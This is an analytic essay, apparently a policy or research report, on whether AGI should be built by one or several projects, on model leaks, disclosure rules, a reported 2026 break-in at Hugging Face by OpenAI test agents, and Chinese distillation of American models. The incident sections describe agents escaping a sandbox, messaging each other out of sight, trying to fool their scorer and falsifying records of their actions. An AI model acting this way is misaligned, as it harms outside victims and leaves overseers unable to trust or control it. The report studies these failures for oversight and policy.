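The most direct objection to having several projects is that each one is another chance to build a misaligned AI. A commenter on *Should there be just one western AGI project?* compares developing AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are catastrophic. If each project carried an independent 5% risk, the total risk would be 14% with three projects and 26% with six. The commenter argues that one project's success wouldn't cancel out another's failure, because destroying humanity is easier than protecting it, so an aligned AI that arrived three months before a misaligned one might not help much.

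Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue its developers' aims. She was also more worried about a misaligned AI with no equals than about one surrounded by powerful aligned systems. Davidson argued that a single responsible company could change how the others behaved. It might share a solution to alignment, prove by experiment that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power, or show that safe development can be profitable. He would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

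The commenter thought a shared solution would be quite likely to help but doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to their competitors. Much of the disagreement is about whether it is easier to spread good results than to contain bad ones. Davidson expected good examples to outweigh bad ones for the next few years, but thought this could reverse once AI was powerful enough to design world-ending weapons. By a later exchange, after several companies had released models that lied to users, he had become more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also probably better than six.

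A leak doesn't fit the urn comparison well, because if the original model is misaligned, a stolen copy is too. The theft duplicates an existing danger without adding an independent one or a new attempt at alignment. A separate attempt, with its own risk of failure, begins when the recipient retrains the model or uses it to build a successor, probably in a hurry and perhaps without the safety research behind the original. Theft therefore adds risk without most of the variety that Hadshar and Davidson value.

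Several projects also give spies more targets. The same commenter supposes that an attack on a single national project would have a 50% chance of success. If three companies each faced a 33% chance, because the spies had to divide their efforts, the chance that at least one attack succeeded would be 70%. Three companies would be as safe as the single project only if each faced a chance of about 21% or lower. This assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently. If the companies all used the same protected hardware, the attacks would tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of at least one theft would be lower.

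Hadshar and Davidson accept that one project would probably be more secure, but ask whether several could be secure enough. They think the government could give two to five projects protection designed to resist leading states. They also doubt that a merged project would be small. Three companies with 100 employees each have 300 possible leakers, while a national project intended to beat China might have 1,000. A merger might also convince China that AGI is worth a much larger effort to steal. They therefore expect centralising to do more to keep weights from weaker thieves than from China.

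### Takeover or dictatorship

People who agree with all of this can still disagree about whether to merge the projects, because they fear different disasters. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. They doubt that this risk outweighs the danger of concentrated power, but they haven't modelled the comparison.

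Suppose a merger would remove a fifth of the risk of an AI takeover and add five percentage points to the risk of permanent dictatorship. If the takeover risk starts at 10%, the merger removes only two points and makes disaster more likely overall. If it starts at 50%, the merger removes ten points and is worth the added risk, assuming the two outcomes are equally bad. A high takeover risk also makes human dictatorship less likely, because people can rule through AI only if they can control it. Nobody has measured these quantities, and Hadshar and Davidson doubt that a merger would reduce takeover risk much.

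The same comparison helps in judging leaks. Someone who mainly feared a coup might find it worthwhile to leak ideas to a domestic competitor, while someone who mainly feared misaligned AI might think it a mistake. A leak that puts stolen weights in a rival state is harder to defend on either view, because it adds a developer without protecting anyone at home. It would appeal most to someone who mainly feared one country dominating all the others. Leaking evidence of abuse to Congress adds little to the danger of misalignment, so people who fear a coup and people who fear misalignment could both welcome it.

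Coups and AI takeovers may also be linked. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone using AI to seize a country would have to trust the AI with a great deal of power and couldn't easily have people supervise it. A misaligned system could then seize power for itself. If so, a check that prevents a coup also makes an AI takeover less likely, which gives people who worry only about misaligned AI a reason to want that check.

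## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the case for disclosure without weights

Outsiders can check on an AI company without a copy of its model, as long as they know what the model can do and what the safety tests found. In a 2025 essay on secret AI projects, Kokotajlo argues that companies should publish this information routinely, so that nobody has to leak it. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, broke into Hugging Face during a test, and the public learned of it within days. The breach is one of the few real cases that bear on his argument, although it did not involve a company hiding a capability surge.

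### Kokotajlo's argument

In the AI Futures Project essay, Kokotajlo predicts that the leaders of a successful project will keep it quiet because publicity could anger the public, spur on rivals or get the project shut down. The few dozen people judging its safety might then have to decide whether an AI should ever lie for a good cause, whether to spend time and money rebuilding a powerful system so that people could follow its reasoning, and whether a system that behaved well was only pretending.

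Kokotajlo compares them to the physicists who calculated, before the first atomic test, whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He expects arguments with equally high stakes inside an AI project, but with fewer calculations and more speculation. He worries most about a system that tries to stop its developers from noticing and fixing a flaw. Once such a system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to the company's computers, a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic.

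By that stage, a leak might not help much. Kokotajlo thinks the company's leaders would tell the president early, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down. A president already involved would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor, and the White House could help suppress or discredit the story.

Kokotajlo no longer fears that openness would start a race, because he expects rivals to race about as hard without it and Chinese spies to learn of a secret project anyway. He also used to think the best protection against a seizure of power was for good people to build AGI first, but he has since concluded that even they would be tempted to abuse it.

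Kokotajlo's proposal keeps the weights secure while opening much of the rest to inspection. Once a company's models reached a set score on certain benchmarks, it would have to publish its best internal results and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. It would also publish its safety case, a detailed argument for why its work doesn't endanger the public, and let employees criticise it online without asking permission. Kokotajlo admits that the same small group would still make the decisions, but many more people could tell them they were wrong.

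### Helping rivals at home

American competitors would also learn from these disclosures, perhaps a lot, since they probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. Published results could show them which research is worth pursuing and help them raise money for it. Researchers with access to a model could also collect its outputs for distillation.

Kokotajlo answers part of this objection. He thinks company leaders and officials exaggerate the harm of disclosure, because China will already know most of what a company publishes and safety arguments don't help anyone build a model faster. This answer works better for China than for a competitor in California, which has no intelligence service. For domestic rivals, he relies on the claim that they are already going about as fast as they can. Even if he is right, a company working at full speed can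 get more from its chips once it learns which ideas worked.

His defenders can reply that people in the industry and their investors tend to hear what is going on anyway, while officials and the public can easily dismiss the same rumours as hype. The public would therefore learn more from an official disclosure than competitors would. The company could also limit how much text each outside researcher generates, which would make distillation harder.

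The rules would have to bind every leading company. If only the most careful companies published their findings, they would help the reckless ones and learn nothing in return.

### How the breach became public

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of how well they could hack. OpenAI had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. The models were supposed to work without internet access, but they found a way online. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, also took part.

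Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the breach, on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that autonomous AI agents carried out from beginning to end. The intruders reached some internal data and login credentials. Hugging Face had informed law enforcement but did not know whose model had been used.

OpenAI did not know about its role either. After one of its alarms went off on 19 July, its investigators asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that OpenAI discovered its role when it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

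Hugging Face's notice therefore made the connection easier to find but did not trigger OpenAI's investigation. The notice also made the attack public before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI might have disclosed its role anyway, but it could hardly have kept that secret once Hugging Face and the police were looking for who was responsible.

Earlier problems on OpenAI's own systems had no outside victim and stayed private for longer. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training began leaving one another unauthorised messages in May, and an internal team noticed late that month. OpenAI disclosed this in August, about ten weeks later. On 27 June, an alert led staff to similar activity in another test, and the responders on duty advised that the test could continue. Agents then knocked out an internal service in early July. The leaders who handled that incident did not know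 how much the agents had been communicating, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

This fits Kokotajlo's fear that too few people would see the evidence of a problem, though here some of the people who saw it were not the ones making the decisions. Outside researchers might have put the warnings together sooner, but OpenAI could also have done more by itself. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitoring system it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It already monitored many of its training runs in a similar way, but not the hacking tests.

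### What outside investigators found

On 26 August, OpenAI published its 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI safety, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked for their analysis but limited it to events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

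*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of unpaid work at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave the investigators more than a thousand complete transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents, all supposed to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

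Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. In July, OpenAI had written that the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Many of them had an impossible task and had already found a way to produce the answer by cheating, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got it.

This explanation is more worrying because an AI that can fool its scorer could cheat on many tests, while a stolen answer is useful only once. The investigators also found that agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The experiments were small, and the agents were trying to mislead the scorer, not people. But anyone who uses such records to judge whether a model is safe would want to know about these results.

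The public might have learned all this even without outsiders, from OpenAI, whose report gives a similar account of the motive. But OpenAI says its report drew on the investigation, so the two accounts are not independent.

The access was still far narrower than Kokotajlo proposed. Three people spent six days with records that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI could remove any information that wasn't already public. The investigators said they would point out important redactions. They did not assess the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans to prevent another breach. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, complained to OpenAI that "six days of supervised access is not public release", according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026).

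None of these accounts describes anyone copying a model's weights. OpenAI deactivated the research prototype, encrypted it and restricted access to it. News of what the prototype could do and details of how it behaved got out, but nobody outside OpenAI gained the ability to run it.

### The training pauses

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at a task, for the newest models it planned to release. Axios reported in August that the pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI used the time to strengthen security and moved staff to safety work.

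The breach was clearly one reason for this caution, but not the only one. OpenAI attributes its new safeguards to the incident "and, separately, the capabilities of our upcoming Astra model". Astra, which went on sale that September as GPT-6 Astra, was better at hacking than its predecessors and might have needed stronger protection even without the July breach.

The effect of the breach is also hard to separate from the effect of the publicity. A company that discovered such an attack in private would have good reason to fix its systems, and OpenAI had recently acted without outside pressure. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published the day before the company's admission, describes how it paused internal access to a different model after the model failed in unexpected ways, then restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring.

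OpenAI paused training for a second time in September, after another research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The September incident prompted the pause, though OpenAI might have reacted less strongly if the July breach had not happened.

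The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems during a pilot outside review. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified this.

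Both pauses show that a leading company will stop some of its training after a serious failure. They are much weaker evidence about whether it would give up its lead. Eleven days is less than a tenth of the four months by which the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and a company can often make up a short delay. OpenAI also restarted its largest run two days after publishing its report on the breach, while Congress was still asking for documents.

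### What publicity achieved elsewhere

Publicity had its clearest effect at Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78: Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI's revelations prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic found that several Claude models had got into three organisations' systems, in incidents dating back to April. If OpenAI had kept its breach secret, Anthropic might not have checked, and the three organisations might not have learned of the intrusions. OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its own agents.

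House members asked for OpenAI's internal logs by 24 August, and the company provided some of them a week later. On 9 September, Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation with a letter asking OpenAI for answers by 1 October. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models.

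Hawley accused OpenAI of knowing that its agents were misbehaving and letting the tests continue. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) points out that the outside assessment he cited did not establish when OpenAI knew. The company's own technical report is better evidence for the charge, because it describes the alert on 27 June and the advice to continue. OpenAI would have had far less reason to publish those details if nobody had known about the attack.

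These inquiries may not lead to regulation. Mother Jones calls the Senate investigation "a mild concession" to growing opposition to the industry and notes that most AI bills have not reached a committee vote. Pressure also came from Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who resigned that same week and warned that AI companies cared more about winning than safety. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) says that the breach contributed to his resignation, so some of his influence on Congress may also stem from the breach.

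Other steps have a weaker connection to OpenAI's admission. On 28 July, a week after the admission, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking the American government to help make a coordinated slowdown possible. But the letter mainly concerned the automation of AI research, and collecting that many signatures probably took longer than a week. In September, OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators more access, but only after Amodei had made a similar commitment for Anthropic in his essay on pacing.

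These accounts contain no sign that the news made a rival speed up. This is only weak support for Kokotajlo's view, because companies seldom announce that they have moved staff or chips in response to a competitor, and rivals already expected OpenAI to have better models than it sold. The published reports also focused on how the agents misbehaved and revealed little about how OpenAI had trained them. News that a company had automated most of its research could have a very different effect.

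### Hugging Face needed an open model

Hugging Face's response is an argument for spreading capable models more widely. Its staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers, so the attackers' data and the stolen credentials stayed on its systems during the analysis. The work took hours rather than the days the company would normally expect.

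If every capable model had been closed, Hugging Face would have had to investigate more slowly or wait for a provider's permission. Clem Delangue, the company's head, concluded that every defender should have broad access to AI. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. It advised defenders to choose and test, before an attack, a model they can run themselves.

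Providers could solve part of the problem by giving trusted defenders versions of their models with fewer restrictions. OpenAI had such a programme and added Hugging Face to it after the breach. This helps only organisations that a provider has already approved, and some may not want to send the provider sensitive data.

GLM-5.2 was not the best model in the world, but it was good enough for this investigation, so defenders did not need a leaked copy of OpenAI's prototype. Attackers can also download open-weight models as easily as defenders can, as Epoch AI's experiment with the Firefox fixes showed for GLM-5.3. Hugging Face's experience supports publishing some capable models, perhaps after a delay, but gives little reason to welcome the theft of the most capable one.

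### The leaked memo in *AI 2027*

The leaked safety memo in *AI 2027* is much closer to what Kokotajlo fears. Until the leak, outsiders don't know about the evidence that OpenBrain's newest model is misaligned or about the argument over whether to stop. The leak leads to a joint committee of officials and executives but doesn't settle what the committee should do.

The evidence in July 2026 was much harder to dismiss than the evidence about OpenBrain's model, because the agents had attacked a real company that had its own records and could give its own account. OpenBrain's critics have only circumstantial evidence about the model's goals, and the company's leaders can argue that the safety team has misread it. They can also cite China's stolen copy as a reason to continue. OpenAI's pauses were short, and there were no reports of a stolen copy, so it lacked that reason to continue.

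Congress also moves faster in *AI 2027* than it has in reality. In the story, it issues subpoenas soon after the memo leaks, whereas OpenAI answered House members' first request late and only in part. This suggests that *AI 2027* may be too optimistic about how much a leak would achieve, although a memo about a model that could build its own successor might get more attention than a break-in at a software company.

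Kokotajlo's essay uses the scenario's two endings to illustrate different dangers. The race ending shows how misaligned systems could deceive their overseers. The slowdown ending shows how a small group could gain enormous power even with an obedient AI. A leaked memo might therefore help prevent the first disaster but leave the second possible, since the people who join the committee become part of the group in control. Kokotajlo's proposal would keep outsiders informed before and after a crisis, which a single memo can't do.

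### Legal duties to report

The July breach became public quickly because it had an outside victim. If a model misbehaves only on its developer's own systems, outsiders depend on the company to report it or on an employee to come forward. Laws in California, New York and the European Union help, but all have gaps.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to send a state office regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. As enacted, the law counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. It also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

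*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not apply to the Hugging Face breach and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident has the same weakness for theft. If a foreign state copied a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not qualify.

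The breach changed OpenAI's position on SB 53. The company had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 November, the state published recommendations for further legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and powers to respond to emergencies. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes them as an attempt to fill a gap in federal oversight.

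New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident after they determine that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. But the 72 hours would not begin until the company recognised the incident, which OpenAI failed to do for several weeks. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees would have to rely on New York's general labour law.

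The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The act largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so a prototype that its developer never means to sell could fall outside the duty, even if employees use it every day. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the act since August 2026, but it offers little protection to an employee worried about something the act allows.

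Kokotajlo's plan would avoid this problem by basing the duty to report on what a model can do inside the company, whether or not it is for sale. The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, also covers internal use and would let the government suspend the development or use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Officials could use that power only if they knew the model existed, so it would work best alongside a duty to report.

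Employees may know about a danger before the company is ready to report it, so whistleblower protection is important. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing employees for reporting a catastrophic danger, but it covers only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed the group. An engineer on another team who found the evidence by chance might have no protection under the act.

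A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard it can be to tell reporting from leaking. In the autumn of 2026, the company fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing company secrets.

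OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it denied that raising safety concerns played any part in its decision to fire them and referred to a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

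Either way, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking out. The three fired researchers wrote in their open letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They said they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when they spoke to outside groups, and they denied being the source of a news story about OpenAI's less easily monitored models.

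Stronger whistleblower laws would not necessarily have protected conversations like these. SB 53 covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It does not list independent evaluators such as METR, so an employee who takes a concern to them first may have no protection under the act.

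## Kimi K3 and the copying of American models

After the Hugging Face breach, outsiders knew more about what OpenAI's models could do, but they couldn't do those things themselves. The Chinese company Moonshot AI may have acquired some of an American model's capabilities when it trained Kimi K3. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a week an American official accused it of training the model on the output of Claude Fable, Anthropic's flagship. Fable was already on sale, so this wasn't a leak from a hidden capability surge, but it is still the nearest real example of a leading company's capabilities passing to a rival without its consent.

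K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks and cost several times less to use than its American competitors, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. But Moonshot admitted to "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Moonshot made K3 available through its own service immediately and published the weights on 27 July.

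### What distillation copies

Through distillation, a copier's model can learn from the original model's answers how to write code, use software tools or divide a long job into steps. It can also learn from scores that the original gives its attempts. According to Just Security, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, in effect used Claude to produce such scores for its own model.

The copier doesn't get the original model's weights, the research behind them or the chips to build a successor. It also needs to have a capable model already. Anthropic attributes 3.4 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. If each had yielded 2,000 words, Moonshot would have had about 7 billion words, while developers train large models on trillions. Seven billion words might be enough to teach a good model new skills, but not to build one from scratch.

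Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, warned in April that distillation can strip away guardrails meant to keep answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". A copy could also lose the original model's refusals to help with weapons if it were trained only on the original's helpful answers.

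Rivals can't query a model that nobody outside the company can use, so fear of copying gives companies another reason to keep their best models internal. Kokotajlo thinks too few people would examine them there.

### The accusations and the replies

In February, before K3 was released, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using hundreds of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's skills in coding, tool use, data analysis and computer vision. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In a later phase, Moonshot allegedly tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

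On 22 July, Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). He also described an internal platform that switched between methods of access to avoid detection. Researchers objected that there was no evidence for the distillation claims, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

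On 8 September, three American security agencies made more detailed accusations in a joint advisory, naming six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The advisory listed the models each company had targeted and how the companies had disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

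That month Anthropic also accused Moonshot of secretly sending almost 300,000 requests from Kimi's users to Claude, mostly to its Opus models, and passing off the answers as Kimi's own. Moonshot allegedly used 5,380 fake accounts for this and later trained Kimi on the answers, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. If that's right, some users based their opinions of Kimi on Claude's answers, and those opinions would be a poor guide to the model that anyone can now download.

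China's government first responded on the day Moonshot published the weights. In the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), a spokesperson said the accusations lacked evidence and ignored how soon Chinese models appeared after American ones. The ministry also said many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In September it repeated that complaint and called distillation a neutral technique that the whole industry used. Even if American companies have distilled Chinese models, that doesn't show whether Moonshot copied Fable.

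The short interval between models is a better argument, since it would have limited how much Moonshot could copy from Fable. But Moonshot could still have copied older Claude models, as Anthropic said it had been doing months earlier.

### How much of K3 came from copying

Nobody has shown how much of K3's ability came from American models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* favours a tough American response but concedes that the share is unknown.

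Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data contained text from Claude, but some of that text could have come from web pages where people had posted Claude's answers. The finding also doesn't show how much the text improved K3, and the agencies' phrase about the "core" of a strategy doesn't measure this either.

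The most direct test would be to train a second K3 without any Claude output and compare the two. Moonshot is best placed to do this, but it would have little reason to pay for an expensive experiment that might prove its accusers right. Anthropic also has a stake in the answer, because it loses customers to a cheaper competitor.

K3 beat Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks, which suggests that Moonshot did more than imitate Opus. The additional capability might have come from learning from Fable or from Moonshot's own research. Copying could have saved Moonshot anywhere from almost no time to months, depending on how much it contributed, but K3 still trailed the best American models when it came out.

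### Whether the recipients are less careful

People who think leaks are dangerous often assume that the recipient will take fewer precautions than the original developer. Transformer asserts that Chinese companies have "much worse safety practices" than American ones but offers no comparison to support this.

Chinese rules from 2023 impose duties on public AI services covering content, privacy and incident handling, and require some services to pass security assessments (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). But the rules' stated scope excludes research and internal use, so a Chinese company that used copied abilities to speed up its own research might face little scrutiny under them.

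The best-documented safety failures of 2026 happened at American companies. OpenAI continued its hacking tests after several warnings, and Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems. These failures may be better documented partly because the companies published more about their mistakes. Many leading developers have written safety policies, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cautions that their effectiveness is largely untested. The evidence is too weak to say with much confidence which country's companies would be more careful with a surge.

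The clearest difference is that Moonshot published the weights of its best model eleven days after announcing it, while Anthropic sells access to Fable and keeps its weights private. OpenAI has published weights only for models weaker than its best. Before publishing weights in 2025, it retrained a model for harmful uses to see how dangerous it could become.

### What changes once anyone can download the weights

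Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't take back the copies or improve their safeguards later, just as with stolen weights. Zhang adds that malicious users can switch off external filters, train away the model's refusals and even add harmful abilities, with nobody watching. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that even if a model's creator trains it not to hack, anyone can download it and train it to hack.

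K3's size limits who can run it privately. Moonshot recommends using at least 64 specialised AI chips, which a state or a large company could obtain but most criminals could not. Criminals could pay a hosting company to run K3 for them, but the host might notice what they were doing.

Smaller open models are easier to run and can be very cheap to use. Britain's AI Security Institute used advertised prices to estimate that one long hacking exercise costs about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. These figures exclude labour and the other costs of a real attack.

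Safeguards that an expert can remove may still be worth including. Many casual users won't have the skill or patience to retrain a model, so its refusals will stop some of them. But they wouldn't stop a foreign intelligence service, which could easily retrain the model.

### How Washington and Beijing reacted

K3 alarmed the US administration, which reportedly considered putting Moonshot on the entity list, a trade blacklist, to discourage American companies from using its models. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot of theft but defended open-weight models and called legitimate distillation "vital" to them.

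Its other measures were mostly defensive. The State Department sent a cable warning about the Chinese companies, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*, and the September advisory recommended ways for American developers to protect their models. The copying had already led three American competitors, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to begin sharing information about attempts to copy their systems.

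In July, China's commerce ministry said it would take "all measures necessary" to defend the country's interests. In September it threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, as Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports. The ministry was still describing U.S. sanctions as a threat at that point. It also said China was willing to hold the talks that the two countries' leaders had already agreed to.

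This is a trade dispute and a source of distrust, but it isn't yet evidence that a leak caused a race. A race would mean companies were developing faster or doing less safety work because of the leak. A strong Chinese model would have worried American officials even if Moonshot had built it without help. Transformer argues that the real reason to act is national security, which doesn't depend on where K3's abilities came from.

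The belief that Moonshot copied Fable could even make the Americans feel less rushed. If K3 depended heavily on Claude, Chinese developers are weaker on their own than K3's scores suggest, and protecting American models might be enough to slow them down. If Moonshot built most of K3 itself, American officials have more reason to fear that Chinese developers will soon catch up.

### DeepSeek's shortage of chips

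In July, somebody leaked remarks that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, had made to his investors. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a leading model, but Huawei could supply only 16,000. If training time rose in proportion to the shortage, a three-month run would take more than three years.

Huawei can't easily make up the difference. It expected to produce 750,000 chips this year for all Chinese AI companies, and DeepSeek alone wanted more than a quarter of them. Liang called the problem "basically unsolvable" for now and expected it to last at least three years.

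Liang may have been making excuses to his investors for slow progress. But Moonshot also lacked computing power, so it stopped accepting new users a few days after launching K3. Transformer also reports that OpenAI planned to use about eight times as much effective compute for its automated research "intern" as DeepSeek had in total.

A company this short of chips could do little to improve on a leaked model, like Y in the worked example. Alexander recalls in a footnote to his Astral Codex Ten essay that people once feared anyone with an open model could become a leading laboratory. He writes that people today can use such a model but not improve on it.

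Chinese companies may have ways around the limit. Kratsios said Moonshot had acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand. Two bills in Congress address these workarounds. The Remote Access Security Act would stop Chinese companies from renting American computing power abroad, and the Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to verify their location.

A leak can also reveal a lab's weakness. Liang's leaked remarks gave any American official who feared that DeepSeek was about to catch up less reason to hurry.

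### Whom withholding slows

Companies often defend keeping a model's weights private by saying that this delays harmful use. Commey uses a mathematical model to examine whose use this delays. In the model, a laboratory has finished a system that helps both attackers and defenders, for example by finding software flaws, and must decide whether to publish the weights.

Sophisticated adversaries, such as states and organised criminals, can look for other ways to get an unpublished capability. They might steal the weights, distil the system, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign company to publish something similar. Defenders, such as the people who maintain widely used software, often have fewer options. Casual attackers have hardly any, so they benefit most from publication.

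Each group finds a substitute at a constant rate of *λ* per year. Its average wait is 1/*λ* years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). In the main scenario, *λ* is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, giving average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance of still having no substitute after a year is 39% for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders, so withholding slows the defenders more.

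That isn't enough to justify publication, because casual attackers get the system too and nobody can take it back. In a simplified version, where harm rises in proportion to capability, publication does better than withholding once the adversaries' rate exceeds

*λ*\* = *ρθ*/(1 − *θ*).

Here *ρ* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, 0.35 a year in the main scenario. *θ* is the net loss from publishing if the adversaries had no other way to get the system, divided by the harm they would do if they had it from the start. If *θ* is 0.5, publishing is better when adversaries would otherwise take less than about 2.9 years on average to get the system. If *θ* is 0.75, that limit falls to about 11 months. If *θ* is 1 or more, withholding is always better.

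Commey then compares four policies in a fuller version, where large gaps between attackers and defenders cause disproportionate harm. A score closer to zero is better.

| Policy | Score in the main scenario | Share of 2,048 scenarios in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Access only through the company | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Early access for chosen defenders, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Publication with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
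| Publication with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The inputs are illustrative and Commey chose their ranges, so the percentages aren't probabilities. Access only through the company is best in 7.7% of scenarios with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones. The level of casual misuse makes a particularly large difference. Company-only access is best in 2.5% of scenarios when casual misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest.

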